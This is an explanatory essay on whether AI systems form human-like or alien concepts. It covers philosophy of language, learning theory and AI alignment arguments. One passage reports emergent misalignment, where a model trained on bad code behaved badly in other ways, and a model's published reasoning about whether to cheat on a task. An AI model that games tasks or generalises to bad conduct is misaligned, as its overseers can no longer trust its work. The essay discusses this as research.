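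If concepts depend on the learner, one way to give a machine human concepts is to build it more like a human. Sotala, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this in a 2015 paper, *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI*. The paper reviews evidence that the brain generates its concepts using a fairly small set of rules and mechanisms. An AI system that used similar ones might learn similar concepts.

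He was responding to Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who had considered teaching an AI human concepts by telling it which of its actions were good and which were bad. They feared that it would generalise wrongly from this feedback because it would lack tendencies that children inherit. Children who learn to share, for instance, draw partly on an inherited tendency to return favours.

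The proposal is aimed at concepts such as *well-being* and *rights*, which nobody can define exactly. In his announcement, *My new paper*, Sotala separates defining a concept from specifying it. Defining a concept means listing conditions that every instance meets and nothing else does. Specifying it can be as simple as building a system that will learn it from examples, as a person can learn the word *moon* when someone points at the moon.

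One of several obstacles the paper names is embodiment, the dependence of human thought on having a human body. A person's concept of a dog may include how its fur feels and how to throw it a ball. A system without hands or skin could copy the brain's learning rules perfectly and still lack the experiences those rules work on.

Evolution has also left traces in human thinking. For example, people seem to have a special aptitude for understanding other people, which may be partly inborn. A small set of general rules wouldn't include such aptitudes, so a designer would have to find and add them one at a time.

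Concepts are also social. People settle the meaning of *rights* by arguing with each other, and different groups settle on different meanings. The psychologist Barsalou (2023), writing about how far languages shape thought, agrees that conceptual systems vary across cultures. So even a machine that formed concepts exactly as people do would need a culture, and its designers would have to choose one.

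The last obstacle is checking whether the copying has worked, which requires comparing a brain with a machine. Sotala points to a brain-scanning experiment by Shinkareva and colleagues (2011), in which twelve people saw names and line drawings of tools and dwellings. For each participant, the researchers trained a program on the brain activity of the others as they read the words, then tested it on that participant's activity while looking at the drawings. The program distinguished tools from dwellings reliably for 8 of the 12. Sotala suggests a similar test for machines, which would match a person's brain activity to an AI's internal states for some concepts and check whether the match holds for the rest.

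The experiment suggests that people with similar backgrounds represent such things similarly. But tools and dwellings are very different, so the test is coarse, and a machine could pass it while having a different concept of *rights* than people do.

These obstacles make the proposal look hard to carry out in full. They also strengthen the case that the learner's build fixes its concepts, because each is a way that concepts depend on something other than the facts. Sotala later proposed a less demanding approach. *Teaching AI Systems Human Values Through Human-Like Concept Learning*, a grant summary from the Future of Life Institute, describes his plan to use existing deep learning methods, on the grounds that the concepts they produce already seem similar to those psychologists have documented.

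### Words with a viewpoint built in

Ordinary words are another kind of evidence. In a discussion of Wentworth's work, one critic argued that many concepts can't be described without describing the person who has them. A cup is *behind* a kettle only for someone looking from a particular place. Something is *salient* only to a learner that attends to some things more than others. To *contaminate* a substance is to add something that someone doesn't want in it. A complete list of the chemicals in a pot of soup wouldn't show that the salt is seasoning and the soap is contamination.

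The critic added words for how things look, such as *jagged* and *dappled*, and metaphors such as "I'm feeling down" and "climbing the corporate ladder". He doubted that anyone could describe the concepts behind these words and metaphors except as whatever a human brain produces when it learns.

Wentworth called this some of the most useful criticism he had received in four years of work. He accepted part of it but disagreed about the visual words. Researchers had found units for edges and dappled textures in convolutional networks, so a system can learn these concepts without a human brain, though it may need vision. He thought *behind* was probably similar, because a robot with one camera would need something like it to predict which objects will disappear from view. He also thought a theory could describe an attentional spotlight without describing most of what a brain does.

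He conceded more about words that carry human values. A mind with different values might still form the concept *contaminate* to predict people, but it would probably have to model much of how people learn and what they want.

Another participant suggested that even salience might depend less on the individual, if the salient things are those that differ most from a natural zero point, as an unusually large object does. The critic replied that a man once attacked by a squirrel will find the danger of squirrels salient for years, though squirrels are nearly always harmless. The other participant answered that there is a fact about how often squirrels attack, so a better-informed learner would correct the man's estimate. But he granted that attacks matter to us only because we mind being bitten.

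Some of these concepts depend on features that many learners would have, such as a location or limited attention, and a machine with those features could easily form the same concepts. Others depend on human preferences. A machine could learn to apply these correctly, but it is hard to see why it would form them if it never had to deal with people.

### Yudkowsky's claim that AI thoughts are alien

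Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, goes much further. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay he last updated in May 2025, he claims that an AI doesn't build its thoughts from the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He makes the claim about GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Even if researchers could see past the numbers in its weights, he expects they would find very little that translates into human thinking. He thinks this is a bigger problem than the weights being hard to read.

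He also argues that imitating human writing won't make an AI think like a human, because words show only the surface of thought and a training set can't include the rest of the process. A system that imitated people very well would have to work out the rest for itself, and it could do this with machinery quite unlike a human's.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop this argument in the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they compare a language model to an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. She learns each one as an individual and may be able to imitate them all, but she doesn't get drunk. If she did, she would confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol and her predictions would get worse. Training that rewarded good predictions would therefore steer her away from getting drunk.

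They also explain why people are misled when they compare a language model's predictions of human behavior with their own. A person can predict what an angry friend will do by imagining being angry herself, since her brain works much like her friend's. A language model starts with nothing like a human brain, so it can't do this and has to learn about anger from the outside. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* states the general principle that a system can predict a process well without resembling it.

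The principle seems correct. The adding program could predict the grid player's moves without representing a grid. But the actress supports a weaker conclusion than the one in *AGI Ruin*. She isn't drunk, but she certainly has the concept *drunk*, and she would have to know more about drunkenness than most of the customers do. If a concept is a way of grouping cases, she and the customers share this one. The example is much better evidence that a language model needn't feel or want what people do than that it lacks their concepts.

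Part of Yudkowsky's claim still holds. The actress may also need concepts that no customer has, such as a way to tell from three slurred words which of forty people is talking. A language model has a similar task on a vast scale, because it must work out from a few lines what sort of person wrote them and what sort of document they come from. Writers know who they are, so they don't face this problem. The concepts a model forms to solve it could well be strange to us, even if the model also has nearly all of ours.

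### Do brains and networks learn in the same way?

Anyone who thinks that concepts depend on the learner's build has to show that brains and artificial networks are built differently. In a long exchange with Sotala in 2015, Jacob Cannell, a programmer working on neural network software, denied that they are. He argued that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts with largely random connections and uses one general method to learn everything from vision to physics, as an artificial network does. In his view, genes fix only the rough plan, such as the number of areas and how they connect. As evidence he cited the first visual area of the cortex, which breaks an image into small striped patterns. Programs that learn from natural images usually arrive at similar patterns in their first stage.

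Cannell also argued that for any set of data, goals and constraints there is only one best way to organise the data, apart from equivalent encodings. Learners that get close to it must therefore organise the data in similar ways.

Sotala replied that this also assumes that the same organisation is best for living cells and computer chips, and that evolution has brought the brain close to it. He found the second assumption plausible for some tasks, such as combining what we see with what we feel, which people do in nearly the ideal way. He found it unlikely for abstract mathematics, which is far too recent for evolution to have prepared us for it. Even if the cortex uses one method throughout, he expected that genes had tuned it to the problems our ancestors faced.

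Cannell's argument about a single best solution seems only to restate the issue, because its conditions include the learner's goals and constraints, which are part of the build. At most, it shows that learners with the same data and similar builds will learn the same concepts. The argument also makes an exception for equivalent encodings, which can use different concepts. For example, a gear's speed and temperature can be encoded as their sum and difference, which carry the same information but are different concepts.

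In a later debate, a critic of views like Cannell's gave the extreme counterexample of a predictor with unlimited computing power that considers every program that could have produced its data and gives more weight to the shorter ones. With the same data as people and the same task of predicting what comes next, it could simulate the world in complete detail and would not need the concepts *dog* or *chair*. A shared world and task are therefore not enough to give learners the same concepts. Learners also need limits that force them to summarise, and a brain and a data centre have different limits.

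Defenders can fairly answer that the argument from natural latents still applies to every learner people will actually build, because each one faces the same physics with limited computing power. The remaining objection is that a learner meets the world at a particular scale and through particular senses. Gravity hardly affects a bacterium swimming in water, but the water's viscosity strongly affects how it moves, so the concept *heavy* would be of little use to it. Today's AI systems don't test this objection properly, because they learn from what people chose to photograph, measure and write down. If their concepts match ours, that may be because their data came from our instruments.

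One participant in the debate suggested a thought experiment that separates build from upbringing. He asked whether alien children brought to Earth and raised on human television, the internet and video games would be more like us than today's language models are. He thought they would, since any similarity in how language models and people learn should be greater for creatures that could build an industrial civilisation. His opponent expected the children to be "mostly earthlings in alien bodies", and considered language models barely alien either, because both would have learned from human culture. He compared the alien children to children from isolated tribes who grow up in a distant society. But children from isolated tribes have human brains, so they only show how much upbringing can do when the build is already the same.

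## The view that shared language brings shared concepts

If growing up with human culture could make alien children think much as people do, language would probably be a large part of the reason. There are two different arguments that a system which uses human language well has human concepts. One is based on how the system learns, and the other on what it takes to count as using a language.

### Predicting what people write

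Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text that people wrote. After "Maya is allergic to nuts, so she sent back the", *baklava* is more likely to come next than *rice pudding*. A model will predict such sentences better if it groups baklava with marzipan and pralines, although the words look nothing alike and writers rarely mention what the three have in common. Memorising sentences isn't enough to predict all the new ones, so training favours a model that represents *contains nuts* in some form.

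The same goes for any concept that influences what people write. A model without that concept would make more errors in predicting their words, and training reduces those errors.

"In some form" is a broad qualifier, however. A model might store a human concept as a long list of special cases, just as the grid player could handle "three numbers that sum to 16" only by memorising eight triples. The argument is also weaker for concepts that rarely appear in text, such as how a bicycle feels just before it tips over, and it doesn't rule out a model forming further concepts that no writer has.

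Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has since joined the AI company Anthropic, used the argument in a 2025 essay against Yudkowsky and Soares's picture of alien minds. He points out that a model learns what *helpful*, *harmless* and *honest* mean from human writing very early in its development. By contrast, natural selection couldn't give people the goal of *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly the spread of one's genes through one's own offspring and those of relatives, because nobody had that concept until recently. The human concepts are already in a language model when developers start to shape its behaviour, so they are more likely to end up guiding that behaviour.

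Carlsmith also mentions that researchers who look inside networks often find features that people can recognise. He warns that selection effects weaken this evidence. Features are easiest to name when they match concepts the researcher already has, so a list of named features will tend to make a network look more human than it is.

### Having a concept and thinking in it

A language model could have a human concept available and not rely on it. Similarly, an astronomer knows what *sunrise* means and uses the word in conversation, but she thinks about the Earth's rotation when she calculates the time of tomorrow's sunrise.

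Del Rivo's essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities about as broad as a person's) asks both whether a human concept, such as *human being*, exists anywhere in a system's ontology and which concepts the system uses in a particular piece of reasoning, such as predicting what someone will do next. Del Rivo partly agrees with the view that learning a language simply is learning the ontology that comes with it. The argument from training text supports that view for the concepts a model has available, but is less informative about the ones it thinks in.

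There is some evidence that models think in human concepts. In experiments on emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad code began to behave badly in other ways too. Carlsmith suggested in a December 2025 talk that the model generalises as if it were inferring what kind of person would write such code. "Write bad code" fitted the training data just as well as "be a bad person". If he is right, a human concept of character determined which of the two the model learned.

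The talk also includes evidence against this view. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, had published a model's written reasoning about whether to cheat on a task. The reasoning keeps repeating phrases such as "they parted illusions" and "disclaim marinade", which use English words in ways that people don't. These phrases may be noise, or they may serve some function for the model that has little to do with the words' dictionary meanings. Carlsmith thinks it is unclear what to make of them.

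Del Rivo expects the answer to vary with the kind of concept. For *dog* or *table*, the features people already use may be the best way to predict what belongs in the group, so a more advanced system would have little reason to abandon them. Theoretical concepts seem more likely to change. Physics has moved far from the basic concepts of the ancient Greeks, while our concept of a dog is much like theirs, and a system that outdid human scientists would probably replace some of our physics concepts too. It would also need specialised concepts for fields where people have none, as people needed *pawn* once they had invented chess.

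Limits on computation work against some of this. Using quantum mechanics to work out where a cannonball will land would take an absurd amount of computation. But a new concept can also make a hard problem easy, and Del Rivo expects these limits to matter less as systems become more capable.

This division by kind seems plausible, and it suggests where the argument from training text stops applying. When a model learns to predict human writing, a concept that people lack is useful only if it helps predict what they write. Once training rewards the model for proving theorems or finding drugs, the most useful concepts may be ones that no writer had.

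### A rabbit runs past

The philosophical argument grew out of a doubt about whether the use of a word can ever establish which concept a speaker expresses with it. In *Translation and Meaning*, a chapter of *Word and Object*, the philosopher Quine (1960) imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and a man says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

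To test it, she asks "Gavagai?" in different situations and notes whether the man agrees. First she has to find out which of his replies, "Evet" or "Yok", means yes. She repeats his own remarks back to him, and he usually answers "Evet", so that is probably yes. Eventually she finds that whatever prompts him to agree to "Gavagai?" would prompt her to agree to "Rabbit?", and likewise for disagreement. Quine says the two sentences have the same stimulus meaning.

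The word *gavagai* could still apply to rabbits, to brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or to rabbit parts still attached to a rabbit. Pointing won't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage and a part of one. The linguist might ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but then she needs a translation for "is the same as", and she can adjust it to suit any of these meanings.

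| | First manual | Second manual |
|---|---|---|
| *gavagai* | rabbit | rabbit stage |
| The phrase she takes to express sameness | is the same as | is a stage of the same animal as |
| Her question when a rabbit comes back | Is this rabbit the same as that one? | Is this rabbit stage a stage of the same animal as that one? |
| Correct answer | Yes | Yes |

Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation is that whole translation manuals can differ in this way, giving incompatible translations of countless sentences even though each manual fits everything the speakers would ever say. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, he thinks there is no fact about which manual is right, not merely that the linguist doesn't know which one is. A bilingual speaker couldn't settle the question either, since another bilingual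 might match the two languages differently while speaking each in exactly the same way. Quine admits he can't produce two complete rival manuals, because the second would take as much work as the first.

The thesis undermines any quick inference from shared words to shared concepts. But it applies to a neighbour who says "rabbit" as much as to a chatbot, so it gives no particular reason to think the chatbot's concept is stranger. The difference it describes also has no practical effect. *Green* and *grue* lead to different predictions about an emerald dug up in 2031, whereas *rabbit* and *rabbit stage* always lead to the same predictions, provided the translator adjusts the rest of the manual.

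Quine deliberately ignored what goes on inside the speaker's head. Researchers can look inside a network and may find out which distinctions it computes when it answers. But they would still have to match those distinctions to English words, and there they would be in much the same position as Quine's linguist.

### Could a language be wholly closed to us?

Quine's linguist has too many translations to choose from. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, considers a language that cannot be translated at all. He ties concepts to language, so people have different systems of concepts only if nobody can translate between their languages. He argues that we could never have grounds to say that a speaker's concepts were completely inaccessible to us.

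Suppose visitors from space make complicated noises and nobody can translate any of them. To count the noises as speech, we would have to credit the visitors with detailed beliefs and intentions, because anyone who asserts something presents herself as believing it. But it is hard to see how we could credit them with the belief that perseverance keeps honour bright unless we could translate their words. So if we can't translate any of the noises, we also lose our grounds for thinking that the visitors are speaking.

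Davidson rejects two other proposed marks of a language, that it organises the world and that it fits the facts. A person can organise a wardrobe only by arranging the things in it, so two languages that organise the same things already have those things in common. If a language fits the facts, its speakers' sentences are mostly true. But to state what would make a foreign sentence true, we have to use our own words, as in "*Schnee ist weiss* is true if and only if snow is white", and doing so translates the sentence.

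A chain of translators doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians tell us that they can translate Plutonian, which we can't. We would have to wonder whether we had mistranslated them. People would face a similar doubt if they relied on one AI system to explain the thoughts of another.

Davidson concludes that interpreters must assume a speaker is right about most things, because they can make sense of her mistakes only if they share many other beliefs with her. People read chatbots' answers, act on them and usually find that they make sense, so by this standard we can understand at least part of a chatbot's language.

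That result holds, but only for what a system puts into words. The small network that sorted shapes by colour had a concept in the sense used here, even though it had no language. A chatbot may likewise group cases internally in ways it never expresses, and Davidson's argument doesn't apply to those groupings.

Davidson's argument also allows for partial failures of translation, and so for some mismatch in concepts. He accepts that one language may have a simple word that another can't match even with a complicated phrase, and that we can make sense of the gap because most of the rest translates. He denies that such gaps amount to a different conceptual scheme, since we can always describe the same disagreement as a difference in belief. But he thinks it equally wrong to say that all speakers share one scheme. Because he asks only whether translation is possible, his argument doesn't limit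 how long or difficult a translation might be.

### When the same word sorts differently

The history of science contains cases where shared language only partly brought shared concepts. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn called successive scientific theories *incommensurable*. The term comes from Greek geometry, where it describes lengths with no common measure, such as the side and diagonal of a square. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn repeatedly stressed that scientists can still compare such theories.

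Astronomers who followed Ptolemy counted the Sun as a planet but not the Earth, while those who followed Copernicus counted the Earth but not the Sun. Both groups called Mars a planet, so a conversation about Mars would not have revealed the difference.

Kuhn came across the problem as a graduate student in the 1940s, when some passages in Aristotle's physics seemed absurd to him. He had been taking *motion* to mean a change of place. For Aristotle it also covered growth and other kinds of change, including coming into existence, and the text made sense once Kuhn read it that way. He later narrowed his claim to small clusters of terms that people define in terms of each other. Translation fails for such a cluster when two theories sort the same objects into groups, and one theory's groups cut across the other's.

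Davidson remarks that Kuhn is brilliant at describing old science in modern language, which suggests that the old and new concepts can't be very different. In *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, Kuhn (1982) distinguishes translating a theory from interpreting it. He argues that some terms of an older theory can't be translated into the language of a later one, but that a historian can still work out what they meant. When Kuhn explains Aristotle's *motion* in English, he teaches the reader a concept for which English had no word. So people can learn a concept they lack, though Kuhn struggled to understand this one and the reader needs a paragraph of explanation.

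These cases also complicate the argument from training text, because human writing contains more than one ontology. A language model is trained on text by followers of both Ptolemy and Copernicus, and predicting what each will write requires both concepts of a planet. Learning human language therefore can't by itself determine which concept the model will use for its own purposes.

### Human words with other meanings

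Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that AI systems could express things that no human sentence expresses, even when their output is in English. They call an output's meaning its content. Metasemantics is the study of what gives an output its content. On one such theory, the name *Aristotle* refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads back to him.

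Many theories of this kind rely on something people have and an AI system may lack, such as the intention to communicate. If a system has no intentions, its output either means nothing or gets its meaning in some other way. So when a credit-scoring program prints "Lucie is high risk", the English words alone don't guarantee that the output means Lucie is high risk.

Someone who agrees with Quine and Davidson might say that an interpreter can always produce some translation. Cappelen and Dever give two replies. An interpreter might recognise that a system was sorting things intelligently but find that no human category sorted them the same way. Or the method might never get started, because it requires a speaker with beliefs and desires, and the system might have neither. Davidson would presumably answer that such a system has no language. In their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen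 and Dever object to the assumption that aliens must either think much as we do or have no language. AI systems are an odd mixture of alien and familiar because people built them.

Their main example is a town where people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. A program searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and identifies a crucial factor that applies to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. People have no word for what these share, but they at least know it is some kind of category, so they might learn it from examples. A program that drew maps and kept redesigning its own methods could be harder to follow. Its maps might come to mix space, time and politics in such a way that nobody could recognise them as maps.

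People could match an unfamiliar concept to the closest one of their own, or they could adopt a new word for it. Cappelen and Dever imagine such a word, *gloobish*. If it means only "whatever the system picks out when its red light flashes", people have gained a label without understanding anything new. They would need *gloobish* to stand for the property itself, and it isn't obvious how people can borrow a meaning from a machine as they do from experts.

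Cappelen and Dever claim only that alien content is possible, and the dying town makes that easy to believe. Their language model example is less persuasive. They suggest that what "snow is white" means in GPT-3's output might depend on how Common Crawl, an archive that supplied training text, extracts text from websites. They accept that not just anything can give an output its meaning. The arrangement of a pet rock's crystals doesn't make the rock say that it's snowing, and a good account of meaning has to fit the role meaning plays, for example in explaining what a speaker does. But the archive's methods don't seem to explain anything about GPT-3's use of "snow is white" that the ordinary meaning doesn't already explain.

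### Telling a different concept from a different belief

If two speakers use the same word for different concepts, some of the differences should show in their behavior. In Davidson's example, a friend watches a ketch sail past and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. The friend may have misjudged its position, or he may use *yawl* for what other people call a ketch. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely.

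We could also tell him where the mast stands. If he replies, "Oh, then it's a ketch," he had a false belief about the mast, but if he replies, "Yes, that's what makes it a yawl," he is using the word differently than we do. Davidson denies that evidence can ever settle whether a difference is in belief or in concept. But after a few such questions, one explanation will usually be much simpler than the other, which is enough for most purposes.

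The test needs cases that the possible concepts classify differently, as with the blue rectangle. Carlsmith imagines someone who is "shmonest" rather than honest, and who rejects a slightly different set of actions. An honest person and a shmonest one might both refuse to tell a plain lie. To distinguish them, we would have to try white lies, statements that are true but misleading, and silences that leave someone with a false impression. People disagree about these too, so we should compare how much a model differs from people with how much people differ from each other, as researchers do when they measure how models and people sort everyday things.

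Asking a language model to define *honest* would be a poor test of the concept it acts on, because its training text contains many definitions. The model could repeat a standard definition but follow a different rule when writing a report on disappointing sales. Its reports are therefore better evidence of that concept, especially if the word *honest* never comes up.

Even then, bad conduct doesn't prove that the concept is different. A person can understand honesty and still lie for money, but she will tend to lie when it benefits her. If a model kept departing from human judgements in the same kinds of case, even when training had given it no incentive to, a different concept would be the better explanation.

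## The view that any concept can be learned at a cost

A fourth view holds that all general learners can learn the same concepts, but that a given concept is harder for some to learn than for others. A general learner is one that could carry out any calculation a computer can, given enough memory and time. On this view, the grid player can learn "three numbers that sum to 16", but with more difficulty than the adding program. Similarly, if a model's concept of honesty turned out to differ from ours, we could still try to learn it.

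### The length of a translator

One measure of price is description length, counted in bits of the learner's own internal language. Suppose Alice and Bob have different internal languages, each able to express any calculation. Write K_A(x) for the length of the shortest description of x in Alice's language, and K_B(x) for the shortest in Bob's. The invariance theorem, which Hu (2025) states in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, is that some constant c satisfies this for every x:

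|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses a translator, a program in Bob's language that reads descriptions in Alice's. Bob can describe any concept by writing the translator followed by Alice's shortest description, so his shortest description is at most as long as the two combined. Alice can do the same in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer translator. Because one translator works for every concept, c doesn't depend on x.

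The number game shows this on a small scale. Suppose the grid player can add but doesn't know which number goes with which cell. There are 84 ways to choose three cells from nine, and specifying which eight of them make up "three numbers that sum to 16" takes about 35 bits. But the grid player could learn the layout of the numbers instead. There are 362,880 possible layouts, so this takes about 18.5 bits, plus about 4 more to pick out 16 from the 19 possible totals. Once the grid player has the layout, "three numbers that sum to 17" takes only another 4 bits, compared with 32 for a list of triples.

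This translator is tiny because the game is tiny. A translator between a person and a large network might have to include much of what the network has learned. Suppose it took a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is small for modern software. The theorem would then allow a concept that takes 10 bits to describe in the network's language to take about a million in a person's. The theorem gives a useful limit only for concepts whose descriptions are much longer than the translator, and nobody knows how long a translator between people and networks would be. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, the psychologists Rule and Piantadosi (2025) rely on the theorem to treat a concept's information content as fairly objective, but they accept that the choice of language matters in practice because minds have finite resources.

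A learner's language also acts as an inductive bias if the learner favours short descriptions. If the learner halves a concept's initial probability for every extra bit in its description, a concept ten bits longer than a rival starts out about a thousand times less likely. An English speaker would therefore start out treating *grue* as less likely than *green*, and someone who grew up with *grue* and *bleen* would do the opposite. The theorem limits how far the two can disagree, but it doesn't show which of them has the better language.

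No program can find the shortest description of everything, so we usually can't calculate these lengths exactly. We can show that a concept needs at most 200 bits by writing a 200-bit description, but as Hu explains, we can't in general prove that no shorter one exists. Any claim that people need a very long description for some machine concept is therefore provisional.

### From bits to examples

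People usually learn from examples, so it helps to convert bits into examples. A standard result called the Occam bound does this. Suppose a learner sees random labelled examples and picks any concept of L bits that fits them all. It wants to be wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases, and it accepts a probability δ of missing this target. The following number of examples is enough:

(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

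To see why, consider a bad concept, one that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. It fits a single random example with probability less than 1 − ε, so it fits m of them with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most 2^L concepts of L bits, so the probability that any bad one fits all m examples is less than 2^L × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

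If ε and δ are both 0.05, a 10-bit concept needs at most (6.93 + 3.00) / 0.05 examples, or about 199. A 200-bit concept needs at most about 2,833. A person who spent ten seconds on each example would need about half an hour for the first concept and nearly eight hours for the second. So Bob might still learn a concept in a day's work even if it is twenty times longer for him than for Alice.

Each extra bit adds about 14 examples to the bound. If a person had to learn the million-bit translator this way, the bound would be about 14 million examples, which would take 13 years of eight-hour days with no days off.

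These numbers are sufficient, but a learner may need far fewer examples. The guarantee also covers only new cases from the same source as the examples. If that source produces only red rectangles and blue circles, the guarantee doesn't cover a blue rectangle, however many examples the learner sees.

### A teacher who picks the examples

*A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme* (2022) defines a teaching set in the usual way, as a set of labelled examples that fits the intended concept and no other candidate. A concept's teaching dimension is the size of its smallest teaching set. The teaching dimension of a whole class of candidates is the largest teaching dimension of any concept in it.

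Suppose a berry is poisonous if it has at least N spots, where N is a whole number from 1 to 1,024. It takes 10 bits to specify N, so the Occam bound is again 199 random examples. But if N is 300, a teacher needs only two examples, a safe berry with 299 spots and a poisonous one with 300, because no other value of N fits both.

Teaching can take many more examples than this. Suppose there are 1,023 kinds of berry and at most one is poisonous. There are again 1,024 candidates, but to establish that every kind is safe, a teacher has to show all 1,023. So many are needed because the learner must identify the concept exactly, a requirement that *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) contrasts with the usual aim of getting close with high probability. If the kinds are equally common, a learner who guessed that all of them were safe would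 almost never be wrong about a berry.

*Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) describes an infinite class in which no concept has a finite teaching set, even though the class is very simple by a standard measure of how many random examples learners need. To see how this can happen, suppose berries above a certain weight are poisonous. A teacher can choose a safe berry and a poisonous one as close in weight as she likes, but there will always be more than one possible limit between them.

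The teacher also has to know which candidates the learner is considering. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) notes that the classic definition covers only a learner that keeps every candidate that fits the examples and rejects the rest. Even for that learner, the two berries are enough only if every candidate is a minimum number of spots. If the learner also considers the rule that an even number of spots means poison, the two berries don't exclude it. A machine choosing examples for people could easily overlook such a rule, because it might not consider the same alternatives that people do.

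After learning a concept, a learner can give it a short name. About 15 bits are enough to pick out one name from a vocabulary of 30,000. If a concept took Bob 200 bits the first time, it takes him about 15 after that, even when he uses it to build other concepts. He needs the full 200 bits again only if he forgets the concept.

### Information and computation

Bits and examples measure information, but learning also takes computation. If we multiply two prime numbers that each have several hundred digits, the product determines the primes. A very short program can find them by trying every possible divisor, so once we have the product, specifying the primes takes almost no further bits. But the program would run for far longer than the age of the universe, and nobody has published a practical method for today's computers.

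One learner's concept can be related to another's in the same way. If Alice's concept is a natural latent, Bob's latent variable determines it, but he may never work it out. The Occam bound does not account for this difficulty. Although 2,833 examples contain enough information to choose a 200-bit concept, there are about 1.6 × 10^60 candidates, far too many to try one by one. A learner needs structure that guides its search. With the spotted berries, for instance, every mistake shows whether to raise or lower N.

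Description length can greatly understate the computation needed to learn a concept, as AlphaZero shows. Its chess concepts follow from the rules of chess, its training program and the random numbers it used. If a short program generated those random numbers, all three could fit in a fairly small file. Anyone with the file would have all the information needed to reproduce the concepts, but would still have to run millions of games to get them.

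A teacher who has already done the computation can save the learner most of this work. For example, if someone tells Bob one of the two primes, he can find the other with a single division. Hu makes a related point about features that a program computes from data. In principle they add nothing, because anyone with the data and the program could compute them, but in practice they may reveal patterns that a limited compressor would miss.

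### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a new concept

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for decades that learning can't produce a fundamentally new concept. Suppose an experimenter calls some objects "daxes", and a woman works out that a dax is anything small or red. On the usual account, she does this by testing hypotheses against the examples. But to test the hypothesis that daxes are small or red, she must already be able to think "small or red". According to Fodor, she has only learned which of her existing concepts the word stands for.

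The argument applies to AI systems too. Rule and Piantadosi note that a network's structure determines, before training, every rule it could express under any setting of its weights, and that training only selects among these rules.

In 1975 Fodor concluded that nobody can learn a language more expressive than one they already know. In 1981 he argued that most of the concepts we have single words for, including *carburetor*, are innate. Attempts to define such concepts in terms of simpler ones had nearly all failed, so he thought that people couldn't have built them that way, and that experience merely triggers them. He admitted, "I am not convinced myself." By 2008 he thought that people couldn't even learn the concept *green or triangular*, though he suggested that the brain might acquire concepts by some process other than learning.

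Rule and Piantadosi accept that learning doesn't increase what a mind could express in principle. They argue that human minds can already express every possible computation, since people can master simple systems of rules that are powerful enough to do so. On their view a concept is a computation, so a new concept can't add expressive power. They also deny that a concept without a definition must have no parts. Even if we can't define *carburetor* in terms of simpler concepts, it may consist of simpler computations, just as a letter in a text file consists of bits.

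Their main proposal is that having a concept is a matter of degree. Let T(c) be the total information in a concept c, and R(c) the information a learner must still get from outside to represent it. The degree to which the learner has the concept is then

T(c) − R(c)

They illustrate this with word processors that can produce the text of *The Hobbit*, which contains about 587,000 bits of information. Every one has a keyboard, so each can produce any text, but some also have unlabelled buttons that insert parts of the book.

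| Word processor | Bits the user must supply | Bits already in the program |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard only | About 587,000 | Almost none |
| One button per sentence | About 52,400 | About 534,600 |
| One button per chapter | About 57 | About 586,943 |
| One button for the whole book | Almost none | Almost all |

The user of the chapter version only has to press 19 buttons in the right order. Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316 bits for the version with about 4,850 sentence buttons, but they seem to have used natural logarithms for that figure. The table gives the correct number of bits.

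On this account, anything that lowers R(c) is a kind of concept learning. That includes the examples that convinced the woman that daxes are small or red, because "small or red" now comes to mind more easily when she hears the word. Part of Fodor's argument still holds, since she had to be able to express the hypothesis before she tested it. But his conclusion is much less surprising if she already had the concept only in the sense that a plain keyboard "has" *The Hobbit*, because somebody could type it. When we compare people with machines, it is therefore useful to ask how much work each still has to do to reach a concept.

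R(c) can even be larger than T(c). Rule and Piantadosi suggest that people may need more information to learn relativity than the theory contains, because they tend to think of space and time as Newton did and this interferes with learning the theory. For the same reason, people could need a lot of information to learn a machine's concept, even if its description was short.

A narrow learner may be unable to learn some concepts at all. The indigo bunting, a migratory bird, learns to navigate by watching the night sky, but the mechanism it uses for this could probably never learn the concept *carburetor*, however much information it received.

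### Memory and time

Even people are general learners only in an idealised sense, because they have limited memory and time. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so it can't directly form a concept that needs six. But it can build two groups of three symbols, name each group, and then combine the two names to form the six-symbol concept. Psychologists call this chunking. In a clear sense, it allows a limited mind to learn something it previously couldn't express.

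The order of lessons therefore matters. A concept may be out of reach until the learner has the right chunks, and then become easy.

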